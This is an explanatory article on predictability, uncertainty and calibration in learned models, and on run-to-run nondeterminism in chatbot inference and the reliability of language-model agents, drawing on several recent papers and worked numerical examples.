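# Predictability and Uncertainty in AI Systems

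## What predictability, uncertainty and novelty mean for a learned model

The predictability of an AI system is how well someone can foresee an outcome of using it. The outcome may be the exact words of a chatbot's answer, whether that answer is correct, or the share of a self-driving car's trips that will end safely next month. No system has a single degree of predictability, because it depends on who is predicting and what information they have. Predictability is easy to confuse with uncertainty and novelty. Uncertainty is how much confidence is attached to a model's output, usually expressed as a probability. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence even when everybody expected the error. Novelty is how much a situation or result differs from what came before.

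### Fitting a model to examples

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build one that reads handwritten digits on envelopes, engineers collect many thousands of pictures of digits, each labelled with the correct answer, and set up a mathematical function that turns a picture into ten probabilities, one per digit. The function has many adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random, so its first guesses are useless. A formula called the loss gives each picture a penalty that grows as the probability on the correct digit shrinks. An optimisation procedure calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the penalty on a batch of pictures, moves them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch. After many passes through the pictures, the penalties are small. Training for the language model behind a chatbot starts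 the same way, with text in place of pictures and the next fragment of text as the correct answer.

The result is a function that fits the examples. The examples do not determine its answers on other pictures, because many parameter settings fit the examples about equally well but give different answers on other pictures. The engineers can look up every parameter, but they still have no general way to predict what the function will do with a new picture without running it.

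The training distribution is the range of situations the examples came from and how often each occurs. If the envelopes came from American post offices, sevens with a crossbar will be rare and Cyrillic letters will be absent. The position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) describes the examples as draws from a joint probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct outputs y. Engineers usually hold back some examples and test the finished model on them. Accuracy on those examples is a good estimate of accuracy on further envelopes from the same offices, but not a reliable one for envelopes from elsewhere.

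Distribution shift means any difference between p(x, y) in training and p(x, y) in use. If the American digit reader is used on French mail, crossed sevens become common. This changes the inputs but not the correct answer for each picture, which researchers call covariate shift. The French 1 has a long upstroke, and an American would read the same mark as a 7, so the same picture now has a different correct answer. This is concept shift, and the model could not have learned the French answer from American mail, however carefully it was trained.

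### Four targets for a prediction

A system's exact output, such as every word of an answer or every turn of a steering wheel, is the hardest thing to predict. If a program gives the same output each time, one could run it beforehand to find out, but many systems vary from run to run, and a car's behaviour also depends on other drivers and pedestrians. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* (preprint 2023, journal version 2026) that predicting full behaviour is mostly hopeless and often unnecessary. A passenger needs to know whether the car will arrive safely but does not need to know each point where it will brake. A firm that asks a chatbot for a marketing speech hopes for wording it could not have predicted. Experts may fail to predict a strong Go program's next move and still correctly predict that it will win.

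The passenger cares about validity, meaning whether the result is good by some chosen measure, such as correctness or safety. Zhou and colleagues mainly aim to forecast validity. This is a separate problem from the one the system solves, and the forecaster may use information that the system never receives, such as how other systems did on similar tasks.

Average performance is an easier target, and the traditional one in machine learning, but it is less useful to someone who needs to predict a particular case. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares AI systems to a high-jumper. If she has cleared 85% of her attempts, that figure is little help in predicting her next jump, because it depends on how high the bar was. But if we know that she can clear two metres and fails above that, we can predict that she will fail at three.

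The remaining target is the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet. A company about to pay for a large training run can base its forecast only on the planned amount of computing and data and the planned number of parameters. Such forecasts generally concern averages over a whole test, so a developer might forecast the next model's average error closely without knowing which questions it will get wrong.

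### Unpredictability as the best reachable score

Forecasts of validity are probabilities, and comparing them requires a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if success follows and 0.49 if failure does. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

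Zhou and colleagues use the example of a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads. A forecaster who knows the coin gives 0.7 on every toss and has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 and an expected log loss of about 0.61. No forecaster can expect a lower score on either measure. Forecasting 0.9 gives an expected Brier score of 0.25. In general, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², where 0.21 comes from the coin's randomness and the squared term from the forecaster's error.

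Their definition of unpredictability follows the same pattern. It is the lowest expected score that any predictor from a limited family can reach:

Q(p, 𝓔, F_b) = min over p̂ in F_b of 𝔼[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is a task (one trip), s is the system, u is the user, and 𝓔 is the distribution of such combinations. V is validity, v is its actual value, p is its true probabilities, and p̂ is the forecast. S is a proper scoring rule. F_b is the family of permitted predictors, and b is their budget of data, computing or input features. The preprint *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the family needs a limit because some things look unpredictable until a new method or more effort reveals a pattern. If every computable predictor were allowed, with unlimited data and time, any system without randomness would count as predictable, even if a passenger with only a weather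 app could not predict it.

Six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, illustrate the definition. Each has an expected validity of 62.5%, or five good trips in eight. Before each trip, we know how winding the road is and how foggy the weather is. Car A's success depends on the winding, car B's on the fog, and C's and D's on both. The failures of E and F have no simple relationship to either. Suppose the family consists of logistic regressions, formulas that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. A and B have low unpredictability when the formula can use one feature, C and D need two, and E and F stay unpredictable even with both.

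A forecaster who knows only the average, and gives 62.5% every time, has an expected Brier score of 0.625 × 0.375, about 0.23, on each of the six cars. The average therefore doesn't show whether an owner can avoid the bad trips. The owner of car A can leave it at home when the road is winding, but the owner of car E can only accept three bad trips in eight or sell the car.

A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, because almost any family of predictors includes one that answers "failure" every time, and that predictor is never wrong. A system that always succeeds also has an unpredictability of zero. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. A version that always picks the right department has 100% accuracy and one that always picks a wrong department has 0%, but both are perfectly predictable.

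Users therefore want conditions in which a system's results are good as well as predictable. These conditions form the operating range, which Zhou and colleagues call the validity envelope. They define it as the largest part of 𝓔 in which expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected score is no worse than σ. Suppose ω is 90% and σ is a Brier score of 0.05. A region with exactly 90% success meets the first requirement, but a predictor that gives 90% throughout scores 0.09 and fails the second. To meet both, the predictor must identify many of the failures inside the region. Outside the range, the system can hand the case to a person or a fallback. For car A, the range is roughly the set of straight roads.

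A low Q is less reassuring than it may seem, because it describes the best predictor in the family, and the one a user has may be much worse. Q is also an average, while the harm from failures is often very uneven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign and some are catastrophic. If a car crashes at random on one trip in ten thousand, the best forecast of its crashes has a Brier score of about 0.0001, which is close to perfect, even though nobody can foresee the crash. Zhou and colleagues allow for this, because V may weigh the harm from failures instead of counting successes, but someone then has to put a number on the harm from a crash.

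### Chance and ignorance

The coin's 0.21 comes from aleatoric uncertainty (*alea* is Latin for a die), which is due to chance or ambiguity in the situation and remains even after collecting more data of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Somebody who picks up the coin for the first time does not know its bias, and a few hundred tosses will mostly remove that uncertainty. For the digit reader, a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7 is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, and a crossed seven is a case of epistemic uncertainty. The distinction appeals to engineers because it seems to show where spending money on more data would help, namely where the uncertainty is epistemic rather than aleatoric.

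To put numbers on the two, researchers often train an ensemble, several networks fitted to the same data from different random starting points. Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out a forecast is. Between two answers, a fifty-fifty forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain one has 0. The standard decomposition, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) states it, takes the entropy of the ensemble's average forecast as total uncertainty and the average of the members' own entropies as aleatoric. The difference is epistemic. In symbols,

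H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

where Y is the answer and Θ is the candidate model. The last term, the mutual information, is how much one would expect to learn about Y by finding out which candidate is right.

If two networks both assign 50% to "seven", the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 0% and the other 100%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but neither forecast has any entropy, so the whole bit is epistemic. If they assign 20% and 80%, 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 bits are epistemic.

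Researchers agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the terms measure what their names suggest, even in a very simple case. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner facing a yes-or-no question. Training has left two candidates for the probability of "yes", exactly 0 or exactly 1, as with a coin that has either two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among candidates, as in the entropy formula, it is at its maximum here. If it means the number of candidates remaining, it is close to zero, because training has ruled out all but two of the infinitely many possible probabilities. Other researchers measure it by distance from the training data, in which case it can't be determined without knowing how many training examples were nearby.

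Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) had raised the case earlier, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They compared it with complete ignorance, usually represented by a belief that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The entropy formula gives 1.00 bit of epistemic uncertainty for the two certainties but only 0.28 for complete ignorance, and counts the other 0.72 as aleatoric. It is strange to attribute most of the uncertainty to chance when the learner has no data. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

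Kirchhof and colleagues go further than the original work when they read it as putting epistemic uncertainty "close to zero" in this case. Wimmer and colleagues claim only that a learner with two candidates left knows more than nothing, so its uncertainty should not be at the maximum. One of their axioms even implies that this learner has at least as much epistemic uncertainty as one whose belief is evenly spread. The axiom requires that spreading a belief outwards around the same average never lowers epistemic uncertainty, and pushing the evenly spread belief out to its ends leaves only the two certainties. The entropy formula is also reasonable as a measure of how much the next observation would help. One toss settles whether a coin has two heads or two tails but reveals little about a coin of unknown bias, so 1.00 and 0.28 are in the right order.

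The definition of aleatoric uncertainty is also unsettled. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, a large error remains however many points are added. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others disagree because a curve could. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that a richer model may explain what is noise in a simpler one. The distinction is even less clear for chatbots. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question has more than one possible answer. More training would not change that, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who held in 2009 that the labels only reflect which uncertainties a modeller intends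 to reduce.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the entropy measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the field's most-cited definition. That definition, from Kendall and Gal (2017), describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In the proof, data can come from two places. Labels at the first place are fair coin flips, and the label at the second equals a hidden bit that has no effect at the first. All the training data come from the first place, but the model has to predict the label at the second. The entropy measure counts the whole bit of uncertainty about that label as epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would have no doubt. Yet no amount of data from the first place would reduce this uncertainty, although a single example from the second would remove it.

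Young proposes to divide epistemic uncertainty according to whether more data of the same kind would remove it or only data from a different source. A defender of the definition of epistemic uncertainty as what "enough data" would remove could reply that this always meant data from any source. Young allows this, but the definition then no longer matches the methods that rely on it. Those methods draw on the same source as before when they send uncertain cases for more sampling or check that an estimate shrinks as the dataset grows. Young's construction is artificial, but the same situation arises in practice, for example when a model trained on American envelopes is used to sort French ones.

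In practice, too, methods often fail to separate the two quantities. Kirchhof and colleagues report a 2024 study by Mucsányi and others in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of a dataset, from 1% to all of it. The noise in the images did not change, yet in three of four set-ups the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the data grew. *Structural Limits* raises the further concern that measured epistemic uncertainty can shrink as models get larger, even where the gaps in their data remain.

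Some model designs, however, can evidently separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, although the formula alone does not guarantee it. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a design whose epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, while its aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement among human annotators where the dataset recorded it. Progress may come from better tests. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) released 13 partly synthetic datasets for which the true uncertainty is known, though they note that no definition is universally accepted.

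In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) propose replacing both terms because, they argue, the two words have to cover too many quantities. "Aleatoric" alone has meant the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, the entropy a model would keep after infinite data, and the average entropy of its current candidates, and these need not be equal. Their own account starts with someone who must act without knowing some fact z and will incur a loss that depends on the act and on z. The person chooses the act with the lowest expected loss given their beliefs, and that expected loss is their uncertainty. It equals the variance when the act is to name a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the act is to state probabilities and the loss is log loss. The same setup yields proper scoring rules, in which a forecast's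 score is the loss, once z is known, from the act that looked best under that forecast.

Reducible uncertainty is then the amount by which further data is expected to reduce uncertainty. It can be calculated only once someone specifies the loss, the learning method and how the data will be gathered. This resolves Young's puzzle by making the choice of source explicit. The entropy formula becomes a rough estimate, based on finite data, of how much infinite data would reduce uncertainty. In models simple enough for exact calculation, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that this estimate could be far off when there were few observations. It was still better than total entropy for choosing which example to label next, so a poor estimate of the effect of infinite data can still help with short-run choices.

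They warn that a model's uncertainty is computed from its own probabilities, which may not match the world. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot show whether a model deserves trust. Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the old terms but would keep them as rough labels, provided that each author defines them. That seems reasonable, since "epistemic" does little harm in a sentence that also names the data that would help, whether that is more American mail or a first batch from France.

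### Calibration and discrimination

Comparing a model's stated confidence with a record of outcomes shows whether that confidence deserves trust. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks successes above failures, regardless of the exact confidence values. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats both as parts of predictability.

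A weather presenter in a town where it rains on 30% of days could announce a 30% chance of rain every evening. She would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, since wet and dry days get the same forecast. Her expected Brier score would be 0.21. A teacher whose class will split evenly between passes and failures could give a 20% chance of passing to every pupil who will pass and 10% to every pupil who will fail. He would have perfect discrimination but terrible calibration, and his Brier score would be 0.325, worse than the 0.25 he would get by giving everyone 50%.

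The teacher's and the presenter's faults need different fixes. The school could use past results to translate the teacher's 20% into "will pass" and his 10% into "will fail", which would make his forecasts flawless. Translation can't improve the presenter's forecasts, because the presenter needs more information about tomorrow.

Calibration also depends on both the forecaster and the set of cases. A digit reader whose 90% confidence answers are right nine times in ten on American mail may not be as well calibrated on French mail. Distribution shift can therefore make a model poorly calibrated even when its parameters stay the same.

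### Unfamiliar inputs and unexpected outputs

"Novel" can describe a model's input or its output. An input is novel when it is unlike the training data. In the extreme case it is out-of-distribution, meaning that the training distribution contained inputs of its kind very rarely or not at all, as with a Cyrillic letter given to the digit reader. An output is novel when people did not expect it. Neither kind of novelty implies the other. A cook can use familiar ingredients to make a dish that nobody had imagined, and a driver who learned in a warm, dry town will probably brake hard and skid the first time they meet ice, as any passer-by could have predicted.

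Aldomà and colleagues argue for treating input novelty as a separate kind of uncertainty, domain uncertainty. It is easy to mistake for epistemic uncertainty. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), how common an input is, and p(y | x), how likely each answer is for that input. An ordinary classifier learns only p(y | x). The digit reader's ten probabilities always add up to 100%, even for a Cyrillic letter, because it has no output for "this is not a digit".

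An ensemble is of limited help because its members learn from the same data and may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, confidently and without disagreement. Their disagreement also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of members, so five networks can reach at most log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, however strange the picture. Aldomà and colleagues recommend that engineers also model p(x), and separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs serve a similar purpose. But a model can still get a familiar input wrong, as the smudged digit shows.

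In the table below, "predictable" means that an outsider with past records could tell in advance whether the answer will be right, "certain" means that the model's confidence is high, and "familiar" means that the training distribution contained many similar inputs. The confidence figures are invented for illustration.

| Case | Predictable | Certain | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader on a clear American seven: 99% confident and practically always right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
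| Digit reader on Cyrillic letters: 99% confident of some digit and always wrong | Yes | Yes | No |
| Car E on an ordinary trip, if its software reports 99% confidence every time | No | Yes | Yes |
| An underconfident digit reader that always ranks the right digit first, at 40% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Digit reader on a common kind of smudge, equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 | No | No | Yes |
| Young's question about the second place, with data only from the first | No | No | No |

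## The same request run again: chatbots and agents that vary between runs

People who ask a chatbot the same question twice usually get two different answers. Most of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random, but some remains after engineers turn the randomness off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, reports running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large language model that anyone can download. With all deliberate randomness turned off, the runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

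### How a chatbot picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, known as a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and draws one token at random according to them. Researchers call this sampling. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores all the tokens again for the next position.

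T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours the leading token. Suppose only two tokens have a meaningful probability of being drawn, and a temperature of 1 gives them 60% and 40%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both figures before rescaling them, which gives 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" means always taking the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then always produce the same text.

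In the Feynman experiment, the 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included his date of birth. They then gave his birthplace, as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8. Both are correct, but a language model computes each token from all the text before it, so from that point on the model had different inputs for the two groups. The answers split further after that, and the 1,000 runs produced 80 different texts.

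### Rounding errors and other people's requests

The first cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gets 1004, rounds it to 1000, and repeats this twice, for a total of 1000. If one processor core adds 1000 and 4 while another adds 4 and 4, their results are 1000 and 8, and the combined 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact answer is 1012. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a language model adds up very long lists of numbers. Thinking Machines Lab added up a list of eight numbers after each of 10,000 shuffles and got 102 different totals.

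Thinking Machines Lab rejects a popular explanation for why the order of additions changes from one run to the next, which is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Some operations do work like that, but the ones a language model needs to write text generally do not. When the company's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result was identical, down to the last bit.

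The order of addition changes because of other users. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, since this makes better use of the hardware. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums for its own share of the requests, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. The order therefore depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is.

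The resulting differences are tiny, and they affect the text only when two tokens have almost the same score. A long answer contains many such near-ties, and choosing a different token at any one of them can change all the text that follows.

This variation shows how predictability depends on what the predictor knows. The server is repeatable in the strict sense that the same complete set of requests would give the same outputs. Someone who could see all the traffic could, in principle, work out which Feynman text would appear, but a user who sees only their own prompt cannot.

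### A fixed order of addition and its price

Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums, so that each sum runs in the same order regardless of batch size. One of these operations is attention, the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. The usual software splits a long sum into a number of pieces that depends on how many cores are free. The new version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 entries always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The result is batch invariance, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as a request getting the same output regardless of the other requests in the batch and its position among them. With the new code, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

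The repair made the server slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a further slowdown when many customers share a server. If one user in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to run on the slower code, which cut the server's output by 56% in one test. The paper suggests that this may be why engineers used repeatable modes mostly for debugging and verification.

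Methods with less computing overhead followed during 2026. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then checks them under fixed conditions and goes back if they differ. *CoRun* pads every batch to the same size, so the software can keep most of its fast code. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable modes, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used batch-invariant code in training its V4 model.

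These modes do not always produce repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared raw logits bit by bit while varying the batch size, cutting long prompts into chunks of different lengths and reusing stored calculations. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four repeatable configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. A difference in the last bit usually leaves the text unchanged, but it can change the text, as the Feynman answers show. Qin and colleagues also built their own server program, with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and reusing stored calculations cannot change the logits. Its logits matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and it generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode, although ordinary servers without the guarantee were still faster. The guarantee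 applies only while the model and set-up stay the same, so a different chip may still produce different text.

Repeatability lets an engineer replay a failure exactly, whatever the server load was at the time. It also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Small numerical differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that updates the model can destabilize training. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a run with no correction for these differences collapsed partway through, while a run in which both programs computed identical numbers went smoothly.

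Repeatable answers can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that returned only zeros would be perfectly repeatable. If a chatbot that has been made repeatable gives the wrong year for a battle, it will give the same wrong year to everyone who types the same question. A repeatable answer to one prompt also doesn't show how the chatbot will answer a prompt that nobody has tried.

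A model's answers can contradict each other even without run-to-run noise. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) compared models' estimates for census tracts with their estimates for the smaller block groups that make up each tract. The census's own figures were exactly consistent, but those of the models, which included gpt-6.1-sol, were not. The paper also simulated consistent models with the same amount of run-to-run noise as the real ones, and none showed as large a mismatch as the real models' averaged answers. A server that gave the same answer on every run would therefore still reproduce the contradiction.

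### Agents that succeed on some runs and fail on others

Variation between runs matters more for agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out tasks in many steps. A chatbot that answers "Queens" on one run and "New York City" on the next does no harm, but an airline's agent that approves the same refund on only three runs out of five treats customers with identical cases differently.

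*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The first, GAIA, supplied 165 questions that require work such as web searches, calculations and reading files. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24.

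Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have no user-adjustable temperature, so their results include some deliberate randomness. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded.

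Their consistency score depends on p, the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

and the researchers average this over all the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task that it always solves, 1 on a task that it always fails, and 0 on a task that it solves half the time.

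An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs at a given task has a consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If the runs are independent, it has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2⁵) of succeeding at least once in five runs, and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding in all five. The same agent can therefore look almost perfect or quite poor depending on which figure its maker reports. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* favours reporting the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

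The table compares three imaginary agents. The first two have the same average success rate.

| Agent | Average success | Consistency | Tasks with at least one success in five | Tasks with five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same four-fifths of tasks and always fails the rest | 80% | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 50% | 0.00 | 97% | 3% |

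The agent in the first row is much easier to manage, because its owner can test it once on each kind of task and avoid giving it the kinds it fails. This works only for tasks the owner has tried or can recognise as similar. With a consistency of 1, the outcome of a new task will be the same every time, but the owner can't predict that outcome from the consistency score.

Measuring consistency over five runs also tends to overstate it. An agent with an 80% chance of success on a task will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck and get a consistency score of 1. Over many such tasks, its measured consistency would average about 0.49, compared with a true value of 0.36.

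### What improved and what did not

Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years the models span, but the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence, rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong because the agent has a short list of tools and a fixed database, while an agent on the open web can proceed in many different ways.

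The agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run, such as searching and reading files, but in a different order. The amount of computing they used was also hard to predict, especially on GAIA, where the same question could take far more on one run than on another.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved clearly in newer models. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Claude Opus 4.7 was underconfident on GAIA. Most models were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Part of the overconfidence in earlier results came from wrong answer keys in the benchmark, because an agent that correctly said it had solved a task was counted as overconfident if the key was wrong. Calibration improved when the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

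Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The τ-bench improvement started from a very low level. For most models on that benchmark, handing the least confident cases to a person would have worked no better than handing over random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. Even if the other models' confidence were right on average, it would not help identify which cases were likely to fail, just as a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day does not help identify which days will be wet.

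The newest models broke fewer of the benchmark's rules, according to a language model that checked the logs. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers kept these results out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

To test the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and missing punctuation. They divided each agent's accuracy on these versions by its accuracy on the originals. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and the error grows over later steps.

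The agents coped much better with broken tools and changed data formats, but the test of broken tools was mild. The researchers introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in their published procedure the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent had to deal with. The researchers also say that their tests cover only a small part of what changes around an agent in real use.

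The measure of sensitivity to wording also has weaknesses. It compares averages, so an agent that fails ten tasks in the original wording and ten different tasks in the new wording gets a perfect score, although a user would find it erratic. The versions of a question also differ in difficulty. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its rewordings already names Paris.

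Models are more consistent on short questions. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, 20 questions such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice. They asked each question in a neutral form and in two other forms, such as with the offer of a tip or a threat, and collected 20 answers to each form. Each of these models gave 60 compatible answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and half of them did so on all 20.

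### Is reliability just another word for ability?

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent. But no current agent reaches that accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can behave as differently as those in the first two rows of the table.

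The objection applies more strongly to the trend over time than to the measurement itself. As an agent learns to do a task, its success rate rises from 0 towards 100%, so its consistency falls until the rate reaches 50% and then rises. Flat consistency over two years could partly mean that agents have gone from reliably failing hard tasks to sometimes solving them. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which they attribute to the larger models' wider choice of methods. Reliable failure may be another reason, since they also found that some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, where accuracy was lower. The explanation makes little difference to someone deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds, because an agent that now succeeds half the time is more capable than one that always failed, but its next result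 is harder to predict.

The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for party ideas wants different ones each time. The researchers reply that users can omit or give less weight to measures that do not suit their purpose. They also distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. A programmer who checks every suggestion can work with a tool that is right 90% of the time, but the same tool may be unacceptable when nobody checks its output.

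The results come from two benchmarks, each run with only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). A different scaffold might give different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* makes the general point that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, so engineers who change a prompt, tool or model must retest whatever the change affects.

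### Steady errors and scattered errors

A model that is wrong in the same way each time needs a different remedy from one whose errors are scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family at least 30 times per question on multiple-choice tests, programming tasks and questions about safety. They then split each model's error into two parts:

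error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its error comes entirely from variance.

If a right answer to a yes-or-no question counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, a model that is right with probability p has an average score of p. Under squared error, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, the error rate. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it equals p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. A model that is right 80% of the time has a squared bias of 0.04, a variance of 0.16 and an incoherence of 0.8. One that is right 20% of the time has a squared bias of 0.64, the same variance and an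 incoherence of 0.2. The two models therefore differ in incoherence even though their answers vary equally. The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the measure, but the researchers report similar patterns with squared error.

They found that incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on every kind of task. Harder questions usually need longer reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer runs were more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. This does not prove that longer reasoning makes answers vary more. Some questions may have only one plausible short argument but many plausible long ones, in which case long arguments would lead to more varied answers whatever the model. Instructing the models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence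 in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the researchers call that last trend noisy. In an artificial task, the researchers trained small models of various sizes to imitate an optimisation procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so most of the remaining error came from variance.

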